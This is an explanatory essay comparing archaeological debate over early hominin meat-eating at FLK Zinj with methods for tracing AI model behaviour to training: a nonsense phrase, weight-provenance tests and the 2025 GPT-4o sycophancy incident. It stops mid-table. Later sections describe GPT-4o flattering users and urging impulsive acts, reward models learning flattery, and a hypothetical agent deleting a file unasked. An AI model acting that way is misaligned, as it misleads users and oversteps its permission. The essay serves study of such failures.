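The sites themselves are a biased sample too. John Hawks points out in *The Olduvai effect* that the sites that have produced the most data on early meat-eating all date from after 1.9 million years ago. FLK Zinj became the centre of the debate partly because its bone surfaces are well preserved.

These losses also affect what archaeologists can infer when they don't find a trace. As with the crater at Chicxulub, not finding a trace counts against a hypothesis only if there was good reason to expect to find it. That depends on how likely the event was to leave the trace, how likely the trace was to survive, and how likely someone was to recognise it. Suppose each probability is 0.9. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of finding the trace is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the chance of not finding it is about 0.27. If the rival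 hypothesis would never produce the trace, not finding it favours the rival by 1/0.27, or nearly 4 to 1. But if the chance of survival falls to 0.1, the ratio drops to about 1.1 to 1, and not finding the trace is almost no evidence against the hypothesis.

Pickering and Domínguez-Rodrigo make this kind of argument from missing breaks. At FLK Zinj, 9–10% of the limb bones are still whole, but hominins who carried stripped bones to the site only for the marrow should have broken nearly all of them. The argument is fair because whole bones survive well and are easy to recognise. It would be weaker if scavenging hominins sometimes had more marrow than they could eat, or if something drove them off before they finished.

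### Feeding carnivores and breaking bones

Blumenschine ran his experiments in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park and Ngorongoro Crater. He cut the meat off some bones with a metal knife and broke them with a hammerstone to imitate hominins working alone. He left other bones, broken in the same way, for hyenas to find. A third set came from carcasses that carnivores had eaten without human involvement. He then counted how many fragments from the middle of the bone had tooth marks.

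When carnivores fed first, more than 80% of these fragments had tooth marks. When hyenas fed on bones already broken with a hammerstone, only 10–15% did, because hyenas have little reason to chew a piece of shaft without meat or marrow. Blumenschine's percentage for FLK Zinj fell between the two, close to the 54.2% that Marie Selvaggio had obtained from bones worked on by carnivores, then people, then carnivores again. Selvaggio argued for the same order of events at FLK Zinj in *Evidence for a three-stage sequence of hominid and carnivore involvement*.

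However, the carnivores in Blumenschine's experiments were mainly hyenas, which crush bones, whereas his account of FLK Zinj required big cats, which mostly eat flesh. Selvaggio's sample mixed the two. Domínguez-Rodrigo, Egeland and Pickering therefore examined bones from the prey of leopards and a cheetah. The bones belonged to a museum collection and couldn't be smashed, so they drew every tooth mark on a digital template of the bone and overlaid the typical fracture lines from sheep bones that people had broken with stones. This gave them the fragments that hominins would have produced. On average, 8.2% of the shaft fragments had tooth marks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4% to 14.0%. When people actually broke the bones of a cow that lions had eaten, 2 of the 17 fragments had tooth marks.

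| History of the bones | Shaft fragments with tooth marks |
|---|---|
| Carnivores first, mainly hyenas | Over 80% |
| People first, then hyenas | 10–15% |
| Leopards or a cheetah first, then simulated breakage by people | 8.2% |
| Mixed carnivores, then people, then carnivores | 54.2% |
| FLK Zinj, Blumenschine's count | Close to the row above |
| FLK Zinj, later recount | Under 20% |

The second and third rows show equifinality, where different causes produce the same observable result. Roughly one shaft fragment in ten has tooth marks whether big cats fed before the hominins or hyenas fed after them. The figure for cats comes from only seven carcasses, but the two histories would be easy to tell apart only if the true figure were several times higher.

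### Two counts of the same tooth marks

The last row of the table shows a recount by Domínguez-Rodrigo and Rebeca Barba, who re-examined the FLK Zinj bones in 2006. They concluded that Blumenschine's team had mistaken many natural marks for tooth marks. Fungi and bacteria around plant roots can etch a buried bone, and some of the pits and grooves look like tooth marks. Blumenschine and Briana Pobiner rejected the criticism as unsubstantiated and methodologically flawed.

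Domínguez-Rodrigo, Bunn and Yravedra (2013), in *A critical re-evaluation of bone surface modification models*, showed how much this disagreement mattered. They compared cut marks, percussion marks and tooth marks together with those on experimental bones. With Blumenschine's tooth-mark count, FLK Zinj resembled none of the experiments. When they used the recount instead, it grouped with the experiments in which people had butchered the carcasses first. They criticised the other side for generating thousands of resampled data sets from a handful of experiments, which makes results look more precise than they are. That criticism also applies to their own analysis, because one of its comparison groups came from four carcasses.

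Analysts can at least measure how often they agree. At Kanjera South, a site in Kenya about 2 million years old, Parkinson and colleagues compared one analyst's identifications with those of earlier observers. The analyst agreed with at least two of them on 88.5% of tooth marks and 92% of cut marks. But observers who trained together may share the same mistakes. Domínguez-Rodrigo, Bunn and Yravedra themselves wanted researchers from other academic traditions to look at the FLK Zinj bones.

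Even if the recount is right, it doesn't show that hominins came first. A rate under 20% rules out hyenas as the first to feed, but not cats. To find out whether the bones still had meat on them when hominins arrived, archaeologists have to look at the marks hominins made.

### Cut marks where lions leave no meat

Domínguez-Rodrigo examined 28 carcasses of medium-sized animals (150 to 350 kilograms) after lions had fed on them in Kenya's Maasai Mara reserve. He found no flesh on the shafts of the upper leg bones. He and his colleagues later called areas that lions strip of flesh "hot zones". Someone who finds a carcass after lions have left has no reason to cut there, so a cut mark in a hot zone suggests that the meat was still on the bone when the cut was made. Many of the cut marks at FLK Zinj are in hot zones.

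Pante, Blumenschine and colleagues (2012), in *Validation of bone surface modification models*, interpreted the cut marks differently. They found more on the humerus (upper foreleg) than on the femur (upper hind leg). Carnivores usually eat the hindquarters first, so Pante and colleagues inferred that hominins typically arrived when a carcass was already partly eaten. They allowed that hominins alone might have processed some carcasses.

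The other side replied that butchers cut the humerus more often even when a carcass is complete. Bunn had seen this among the Hadza, present-day foragers in Tanzania, and thought it was due to the shape of the bones and the way the muscles attach to them. Domínguez-Rodrigo, Bunn and Yravedra also compared the femur fragments with two reference groups. In 35 collections of bones from much later sites in Spain, where other evidence indicates that people had the carcasses first, an average of about 20% had cut marks. When people butchered carcasses after lions had fed, the average was about 2%.

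Researchers disagree about how many femur fragments at FLK Zinj have cut marks. Their counts range from 3 to 11, or from 12.5% to 24.4% of the fragments each examined. Even the lowest percentage, from Pante and colleagues, is about six times the average for carcasses that lions had stripped. This comparison is stronger evidence than the tooth marks because it holds whichever count is correct.

Hominins who got carcasses with meat still on the bone hadn't necessarily hunted the animals. They might have driven lions away from a fresh kill, which archaeologists call confrontational or active scavenging. Cut marks can't distinguish the two, because both would leave the same marks. Bunn and Travis Pickering tried to distinguish them by the ages of the animals. Hominins who took carcasses from lions should have left bones with the same mix of ages as lion prey, which includes more old animals than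 a typical herd. At FLK Zinj most of the medium-sized animals were adults in their prime, a pattern that archaeologists usually attribute to ambush hunting at much later sites. Parkinson, in *A GIS Image Analysis Approach to Documenting Oldowan Hominin Carcass Acquisition*, also concluded that hominins had early access to carcasses at FLK Zinj, but thought they might have hunted the smaller animals and actively scavenged the larger ones.

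### Where the dispute stands

Recent work has tried to replace judgment by eye with machine learning. Domínguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues (2021), in *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic*, used six algorithms to compare the positions of cut marks at FLK Zinj and two nearby sites with those in butchery experiments. Most of the algorithms placed FLK Zinj with the carcasses that people had butchered whole, one of them with a probability of 0.91. That probability fell to between 0.51 and 0.55 after the researchers added artificial carcasses to make the experimental data more varied.

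This comparison also has a design flaw, because the whole carcasses were deer and sheep, whereas those from lion kills were warthog, zebra and wildebeest. An algorithm that separates the two groups perfectly may have learned partly from differences between the animals.

A year later Cobo-Sánchez and colleagues trained image-recognition models on tooth marks made by lions and hyenas and applied them to 35 marks from DS, a site in the same thin layer of clay as FLK Zinj. Hyenas had made most of the marks that could be identified securely. The researchers took the absence of lion marks from most carcasses as evidence that hominins had reached the carcasses first. Lions mark few shaft fragments, so this argument requires a large number of bones. The models also had no category for leopards or the extinct sabertooth cats.

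Lloyd Courtenay, who co-wrote the paper, has since become a critic of the method. Courtenay and colleagues (2024) concluded, in the words of their title, that *Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision Is Not Yet the Answer to Taphonomic Equifinality*. Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reassessing deep learning (and meta-learning) computer vision as an efficient method* that the critics had mishandled small and unbalanced data sets, partly by making the training set even smaller.

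A 2025 finding complicates the hunting hypothesis. Rice University announced in *Rice anthropologist among first to use AI to uncover new clues* that Domínguez-Rodrigo's team had identified leopard bites on *Homo habilis* fossils from Olduvai. *Homo habilis* had been an obvious candidate for the butcher of FLK Zinj, but Domínguez-Rodrigo wrote in October 2025 that a species leopards preyed on hardly matches the image of a hunter of large animals. He suggested the larger *Homo erectus* instead, which leaves open what *Homo habilis* was doing at the sites.

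In 2026 Frances Forrest and colleagues published a study of butchered bones about 1.6 million years old from Koobi Fora in Kenya. *Foraging behavior in early humans*, in Popular Archaeology, reports that the remains were consistent with hunting or aggressive scavenging, and that few had tooth marks. The scarcity of tooth marks is weak evidence by itself, because cats that fed first would also have left few.

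Some of the debate has moved to an earlier period. Pobiner (2020), in *The zooarchaeology and paleoecology of early hominin scavenging*, reviewed the evidence that hominins lived partly by scavenging before 2 million years ago. Domínguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues agree that any such phase must have occurred at least that long ago. At FLK Zinj, the cut marks make it likely that hominins often got the meat before carnivores did. The case that they killed the animals is less secure and rests heavily on the ages of the prey. Much of the support for both conclusions comes from overlapping groups of researchers, so their studies provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would.

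### From living lions to extinct ones

All of these comparisons apply results from the present to the past. Binford gave the best-known defence of doing so. He argued that archaeologists see only motionless remains and have to infer the activity that produced them. He said the link between the two can be studied only in the present, where both are visible. Binford had himself recorded the bones left by Nunamiut hunters in Alaska and by wolves. He called this kind of work middle-range research.

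Reasoning from experiments assumes that a process which leaves a certain mark today left the same mark in the past. To work backwards from the mark to its cause, archaeologists must also assume that nothing else produced the same mark. This second assumption can fail because of equifinality, as the tooth-mark rates show. The first fails if the experiment doesn't match the ancient conditions, as when hyenas stood in for cats. Critics have also pointed out that some experimenters used metal knives or scraped bones more than a hungry hominin would, and that only four of the 47 carcasses in one study were of the size most common at FLK Zinj.

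No experiment can match the past in every respect, so archaeologists need a way to decide which mismatches matter. The philosopher Alison Wylie offered one in *The Reaction against Analogy* (1985). Many archaeologists distrusted analogies because earlier writers had simply attributed the customs of living foragers to ancient people. Wylie thought archaeologists couldn't do without analogies but could tell good ones from bad.

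She distinguished formal from relational analogies. A formal analogy relies on several resemblances. For example, the hominins of Olduvai used tools and lived in East Africa, as the Hadza do, so perhaps they also hunted as the Hadza do. This argument is weak because nothing ties the shared features to the hunting. A relational analogy includes a reason why the features go together, preferably a causal one. Researchers can strengthen it by varying the conditions in the present to find out what the connection depends on, and by looking for independent evidence that those conditions existed in the past.

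By this standard, identifying cut marks is a good analogy. A stone edge leaves a V-shaped groove with fine scratches inside it, while a tooth leaves a smoother, U-shaped one. The difference depends on the shape and hardness of stone, tooth and bone, and archaeologists have good reason to think these materials behaved the same way 1.84 million years ago. Other things can leave similar marks, such as sand grains under a trampling hoof, but analysts know what signs to look for.

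The hot zones are a weaker analogy, because how much meat a lion leaves depends on behaviour as well as anatomy. In the Serengeti, many carnivores compete for food. Parkinson and colleagues found that bone ends at Kanjera South had survived better than in Blumenschine's experiments, and inferred that competition there was lower. Cats facing less competition might have left more meat, perhaps even in the hot zones. Some researchers working in Spain have also argued that sabertooths couldn't strip a carcass efficiently and left a lot of flesh. If so, a hominin who arrived after a sabertooth could have made cut marks that suggest first access.

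Fossil evidence can answer some of these doubts. Cobo-Sánchez and colleagues had to assume that ancient hyenas left marks like those of living ones. They supported this assumption with measurements of fossil hyena teeth from Olduvai, most of which fall within the modern range. The same check can't be made for a sabertooth using any living cat.

### Rebuilding the scene for a model

Investigators who rerun an AI model avoid several of these difficulties. A saved copy of the model has the same weights as the one that caused the harm, so they don't have to argue that the mechanism has stayed the same, as researchers must when living lions stand in for the cats of ancient Olduvai. They can change a single sentence between runs, whereas the butchery experiments often changed the species, place and condition of the carcass together. They can also collect thousands of runs, while some conclusions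 about FLK Zinj depend on four carcasses.

The remaining weakness is that investigators have to rebuild the model's surroundings from what survives. Blumenschine's experiments worked as he intended and measured what hyenas do, but his explanation also depended on what cats do. Investigators can make the same kind of mistake if they rebuild a coding project without an earlier message, a broken tool or a file that influenced the agent. The reruns will then give a precise answer about a situation that never occurred, and adding more of them won't reveal the error. A model may also behave differently if the rebuilt surroundings look like a test, just as archaeologists worry that caged carnivores chew bones differently from wild ones.

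Equifinality can also return. Suppose the agent that deleted app/settings.old also deletes it in two different reconstructions. In one, the developer's instruction is the only mention of the file. In the other, the agent had been asked to clear out old settings in an earlier message that is now lost. More reruns would show how often each situation leads to the deletion. If the rates are similar, the investigators can choose between the reconstructions only by finding evidence of whether the earlier message existed, such as a reply to it or a copy in the developer's email.

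## A nonsense phrase in language models: dating an error from outputs and weights alone

Investigators need a record of an incident to reconstruct its circumstances, but sometimes they have only the model, or only the ability to send it prompts. Three researchers at Queensland University of Technology faced this problem in 2025 when they tried to find out how several language models had picked up "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless scientific term.

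Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, but "vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist. In November 2022 a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a journal article and flagged it on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the chemist told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud. Magazinov found more examples, mostly in papers with authors from Iran. Springer Nature later retracted the first article. Elsevier defended the phrase in another article as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but eventually issued a correction.

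In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) counted 22 papers containing the phrase by April 2025. They called the phrase a digital fossil, an error that AI systems have preserved and that is nearly impossible to remove.

### Two possible origins

Snoswell and colleagues trace the phrase to two unrelated mistakes. The first occurred when two 1950s articles from *Bacteriological Reviews*, printed in columns, were digitised. The software read straight across the gap between columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the next. Magazinov had already suggested this explanation for a 1959 article, in which "vegetative cell wall" appears beside "by means of electron microscopy".

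The second explanation is a mix-up between the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning", which differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. When the publisher MDPI corrected a different article, it changed "vegetative" to "scanning", which fits this explanation. But scanning microscopes are so common that authors who copied the phrase from somewhere else might also have meant a scanning microscope.

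Magazinov suspected that an AI model had learned the phrase from the misread page and produced text that a network of fraudsters then plagiarised. This theory can't explain the 2017 and 2019 papers, because the earliest model known to produce the phrase, OpenAI's GPT-3, came out in 2020. The Queensland team's tests support only the part of the theory that says models learned the phrase, and don't show how it got into any of the papers. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* goes further and says the team seemingly proved Magazinov right.

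Language models may well have helped to spread the phrase in the 2020s, but repeated mistranslation or copying within one network of authors could also have spread it. The number of Iranian authors among Magazinov's early finds favours the last two explanations, since a model with users all over the world should have put the phrase into papers from many countries. An investigator would need a paper's drafts or its authors' chat history to establish how the phrase got into that paper.

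### Comparing successive models

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the 1950s articles and checking whether they continued with the nonsense phrase or something sensible. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, and the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it, but the earlier GPT-2 and Google's BERT did not. In one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times more likely than the next candidate.

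The researchers concluded that the phrase entered the training data between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Kevin Witzenberger told Freethink that "we know kind of when this must have happened". Geologists reason similarly when a fossil appears in one layer but not in the layer below. Both inferences could be wrong, because the phrase or fossil may have been present earlier without anyone having found it.

GPT-2 might have seen the phrase in training and still failed to reproduce it, because smaller models generally memorise less and GPT-2 has less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3. Suppose, with an invented number, that a model of GPT-2's size reproduces a phrase from its training data only 20% of the time. It would then fail 80% of the time even on phrases it had seen, so its failure favours the phrase's absence by only 1/0.8, or 1.25 to 1.

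Testing different sizes of GPT-3 could separate the effect of size from that of data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes eight versions with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens. If a version about as large as GPT-2 also produced the phrase, the difference in size could not explain why GPT-2 didn't. Snoswell and colleagues don't report such a test. Their comparison with BERT is even weaker, because BERT's designers built it to fill gaps in a text rather than continue it.

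Even a reliable bracket wouldn't date the phrase's first appearance online. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), OpenAI trained GPT-2 only on non-Wikipedia web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that Google trained BERT on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. An old bacteriology article could have been online for years without entering either training set. The way developers gathered text, a formation process in the archaeologists' sense, changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

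### Why the source remained an inference

Snoswell and colleagues compared what they knew about the models' training data and named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the most likely source. Freethink points out that they could do this only because OpenAI had listed GPT-3's sources. Other sources on that list remain possible.

| Source of GPT-3's training text | Share of the training mix | Average times used | Could it have supplied the phrase? |
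|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 0.44 | Yes, if the filter kept a page containing it |
| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | Possibly, because OpenAI collected links over a longer period than for GPT-2 |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | Unknown |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | Unknown |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | Unlikely, because BERT's training data included it too |

Common Crawl is a sensible first guess for the source of the phrase, since it supplied 410 billion of the 499 billion tokens available. But nobody outside OpenAI could rule out the two book collections, which the company still hadn't released when *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) came out.

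Snoswell and colleagues explain that Common Crawl is millions of gigabytes, too much for most researchers outside large technology companies to process. Developers also keep their training data secret, and copyright claims have hindered attempts to reconstruct it. Newer search indexes make it more practical to look for an exact phrase in collections this large. But finding the misread articles in the archive wouldn't show that GPT-3 had learned from them.

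OpenAI's filter reduced 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. Each page that passed the filter then had about a 44% chance of being used in training. If both articles passed, the chance that GPT-3 saw at least one was 1 − 0.56², or about 69%.

The Common Crawl snapshots OpenAI used, from 2016 to 2019, may also have contained the phrase in more than one place, since they could include the Iranian papers as well as the scans. GPT-3's ability to complete snippets of the 1950s articles suggests that it learned the phrase from the scans, but prompts taken from the Iranian captions would make a useful comparison. A model that had learned the phrase only from the captions should complete those prompts more readily than the article snippets.

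To show that a particular page was the cause, someone would have to retrain the model without it. OpenAI had meant to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in. Even after finding the mistake, the company decided that retraining would cost too much.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044* describes the cause only as possible contamination from Common Crawl, which is about as much as the evidence supports. It dates the incident to 15 April 2025, the day Snoswell and colleagues published their account, though GPT-3 must have learned the phrase by 2020. A model trained after their account was published may have learned the phrase from articles about the error, so investigators repeating the test need the older models.

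### What training leaves in the weights

Prompting shows whether a model has learned something, and researchers have also tried to find out when it learned it. Training on a passage adjusts the weights so that the model gives that passage a slightly higher probability, and training on the next passage partly undoes this by changing the same weights. The finished model therefore tends to give slightly higher probabilities to passages from late in training than to similar ones from early in training.

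*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a test of whether one model derives from another. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has erased and reused, with the older writing still faintly visible. The researchers take passages from a training run whose data order they know and measure the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. They calculate the rank correlation ρ between that probability and the passage's position in the training order. Developers usually shuffle their data, so a model with no connection to that run should show no correlation except by chance.

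The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but enough passages can make even a tiny correlation convincing. For a small ρ and *n* passages, the test statistic is roughly

t ≈ ρ√n.

When ρ = 0.01, *t* is about 0.3 for 1,000 passages, which often happens by chance, but 10 for a million passages, which almost never would.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of data) from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a developer might have to damage a model to escape detection.

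The test also exposed an error in the documentation for one Pythia model, which listed its training data as the version without duplicates. The model's probabilities instead matched the training order of the version with duplicates, and the probability of such a match arising by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁰. An investigator who relied on the documentation would have searched the wrong data.

Identifying a model from its text alone is harder. One method counts phrases that the text shares with successive batches of training data, and it needed several hundred thousand tokens to work consistently. Another retrains copies of the original model on the last part of its data in a new order, then checks whether the original assigns the text a higher probability than the copies do. With very small models trained on simple stories, 320 tokens were enough. This method stopped working after fine-tuning on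 about 1% as many documents as the original training had used.

Investigators can use these tests to find out whose model is behind an anonymous chatbot. But the tests require the training data in its original order, which a developer can check internally and outsiders seldom have. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that companies could disclose the order of just a part, such as the Wikipedia articles. The method also can't date a single passage, because the correlation is so weak that it shows up only across thousands or millions of passages. It therefore couldn't establish when GPT-3 was trained on a misread page of *Bacteriological Reviews*.

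### Reading recency from a model's activity

A model's internal activity may also carry information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced each name with a made-up one so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about, for example, Cleopatra. Then they asked about the made-up names in wording the model hadn't seen and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

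When the researchers averaged the activations for each set and viewed the averages along a suitable direction, the six points lay almost on a straight line in the order of training. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to tell names in the first set from names in the sixth. It was right about 90% of the time on names left out of the probe's training, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjacent sets were harder to tell apart.

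However, a set's position on the line does not show when the model first learned it. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, that set moved to the recent end. Tripling the number of passes through a set also moved it towards the recent end, so a set that looks recent may just be one that the model saw more often.

Further training weakened the signal but didn't erase it. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy had fallen to about 63%. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations, such as differences in the model's confidence, but they can't fully explain why any of the signal survived when all the names had by then appeared equally recently.

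The results were much poorer for individual pieces of training text. In a separate experiment, two training stages included the same people but different questions, and the probe had to identify which stage had contained a particular question. It was right about 60% of the time, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. That accuracy is too low for an investigator who wants to date one sentence. The probe also needs examples with a known place in the training order.

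These models had at most 8 billion weights, and the experiments covered only fine-tuning on artificial data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a direction found this way might help recover the order of a model's original training, but they leave that to later work.

### Comparing a model with its earlier copy

Investigators who have the model from before and after a stage of fine-tuning can work without the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) gave both versions the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They used only the first five tokens of each sample.

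The average difference is a long list of numbers, so the researchers used two interpretability tools to interpret it. The first translates the difference into words the model associates with it. The second adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the first tool produced words such as "culinary", and the second made the model respond to an unrelated request for a joke with cooking instructions.

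Minder and colleagues applied this to 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for study. They gave the results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both versions of a model before guessing the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent got at least the broad purpose right for 91% of the models. A second agent, which could send 50 prompts but didn't have the results, did so for 39%. The first agent identified most of the details for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

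The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns cakes, the model can improve its predictions by shifting permanently towards cakes, whatever text it receives. When they replaced the shifted part of the activations with the same part from the original model, predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse, while predictions of ordinary text got better in two of the three models tested.

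This explanation also shows where the method fails. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the subject weakened the trace considerably. When the amounts were equal, the agents on average no longer identified even the broad purpose. Ordinary training for conversation, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method suits an investigator who suspects that someone gave a model narrow extra training, but it would be little help in finding one bad phrase among the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 processed.

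### When the data shows no sign of the trait

A search for "vegetative electron microscopy" can work in principle because the text from which a model learned the phrase presumably contained it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also acquire a trait from data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their design. A teacher model is told, for example, "You are obsessed with cats" and then does an unrelated task such as continuing the sequence 845, 778, 982. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the teacher's numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically names cats.

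Cloud and colleagues found this effect, which they named subliminal learning, reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They also found it in an open model from the Qwen family, and another group reported it in one of Google's Gemma models. Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether the same explanation holds for the GPT models.

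Even if the effect occurs only with some training methods, it weakens the case for ruling out the student's training data as the source of its preference when a search for cats finds nothing. The search would find nothing whether or not the numbers caused the preference, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The same is true when a person checks every line. A search that finds nothing is good evidence against a literal cause, such as a copied phrase, but poor evidence against training data as the source of a tendency.

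The student's weights were more informative than its data. Minder and colleagues included one of these models that prefer cats among their 33 models, and the difference in its activations translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Their agent identified the preference without sending any prompts. The agent couldn't have worked out from this that lists of numbers caused the preference, because a model trained on stories about cats might show a similar difference.

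To test whether the numbers caused the preference for cats, investigators would have to fine-tune the original model on them again, then fine-tune another copy on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. If only the first copy came to prefer cats, they could conclude that the first teacher's numbers were the cause. Goodfire ran a similar experiment when it repeated a training stage on OLMo 2. But investigators would have to know how the numbers were made to think of this comparison. The instruction about cats existed only in the teacher's prompt, so a company that keeps the data but discards the prompt loses the most useful clue.

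### What investigators can settle without records

Suppose the company behind the agent that deleted app/settings.old has kept every version of its model but no transcripts or training records. Investigators could still give each version many similar requests and find out which versions delete files, how often, and under what wording. If the habit appears abruptly in one version, they can bracket its origin between that version and the one before. They can trust this bracket more than the one for the nonsense phrase if the two versions are the same size and equally able to do the task.

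They could then compare the activations of the versions from just before and after the deletions began. If the company had fine-tuned the model on a narrow set of programming exercises in between, they might be able to identify the subject of that training from the difference. This would give them a possible cause, but it wouldn't show that the exercises caused the deletions. A reward for passing tests, a batch of examples from another model or a change in the mix of data could each have produced the same behavior. To tell these causes apart, they would need the training records and, ideally, another training run with the suspected cause removed.

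All of this concerns the model's tendencies, not the original run. If the transcript is gone, investigators may be able to show that the model was prone to deleting such files but still not know why it deleted this one.

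## Flattery and goblins: two OpenAI behaviours traced back to training

OpenAI has investigated two odd behaviours in its own models with far more evidence than the Queensland researchers had. It had the users' conversations, the reward signals, the training data and earlier versions of each model. An update in April 2025 caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. Later that year, newer models began to mention goblins when nobody had asked about them. OpenAI traced both behaviours to training, but its case is much more specific for the goblins.

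### Two explanations in one week

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

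Outsiders had little information about what had changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) pointed out the day after the release that OpenAI had published no changelog. The company had mentioned changes to how the model saved memories, better science and engineering skills, and a more intuitive feel. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that some users suspected a change in the system prompt.

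On 29 April OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a single cause. While adjusting the model's default personality, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin".

OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Willison compared this account to a good post-mortem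 of a service outage.

Both explanations involve user feedback, but they suggest different repairs. If the feedback signal alone caused the behaviour, OpenAI could remove it or give it less weight. If several changes caused it together, removing that signal might fix this model, but another combination of changes could still cause problems in the next update.

The May account was also more tentative, and others dropped some of its caution when they repeated it. OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory feature make the flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* stated without qualification that the feature had made the effect even stronger.

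### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on standard sets of questions, checks its safety, has experienced staff talk to it, and tries it on a small number of users. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that these checks produce hundreds of signals. The standard tests of the April update generally looked good, as did the user trial. Some expert testers worried more about the model's tone and style than about flattery, and no release test measured sycophancy.

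The user trial couldn't make up for that missing test. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it used for the new reward signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering. A good trial result therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to distinguish between the two.

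People seem to like being flattered. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Participants who received validating advice were less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict with someone else, yet they trusted the validating assistants more and preferred them.

Developers at Meta ran into a related problem with chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "have a good night" are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings therefore learned to favour flattery. The developers used this model only to help choose among candidate answers for training, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning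 from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar problem with "love" reactions. A reward model's predictions of these reactions closely matched the live rates across ten updates, but used alone, the model would have given too much weight to a positive tone.

The Meta team also measured win rates on a second set of conversations, from internal testers, a check that OpenAI's trial lacked. When one version overfitted its reward model, its win rate rose to 70.7% on user conversations, well above the usual range, but fell to 43.7% on the testers' conversations. The disagreement was a warning, and the version did turn out to be less engaging.

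### Separating causes that act together

The Meta studies make it plausible that thumbs-up ratings pushed GPT-4o towards flattery, but they can't show how much of the flattery came from those ratings and how much from the other changes. That is hard to establish because the effect of one change can depend on another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward signal scores a frank answer 1.0 point above a flattering one. A developer adds a feedback signal that favours the flattering answer by 0.6 points and halves the weight of the primary signal, which then favours the frank answer by only 0.5 points.

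| Version | Frank answer's lead | What training reinforces |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 1.0 | Frankness |
| Feedback signal only | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | Frankness |
| Halved primary signal only | 0.5 | Frankness |
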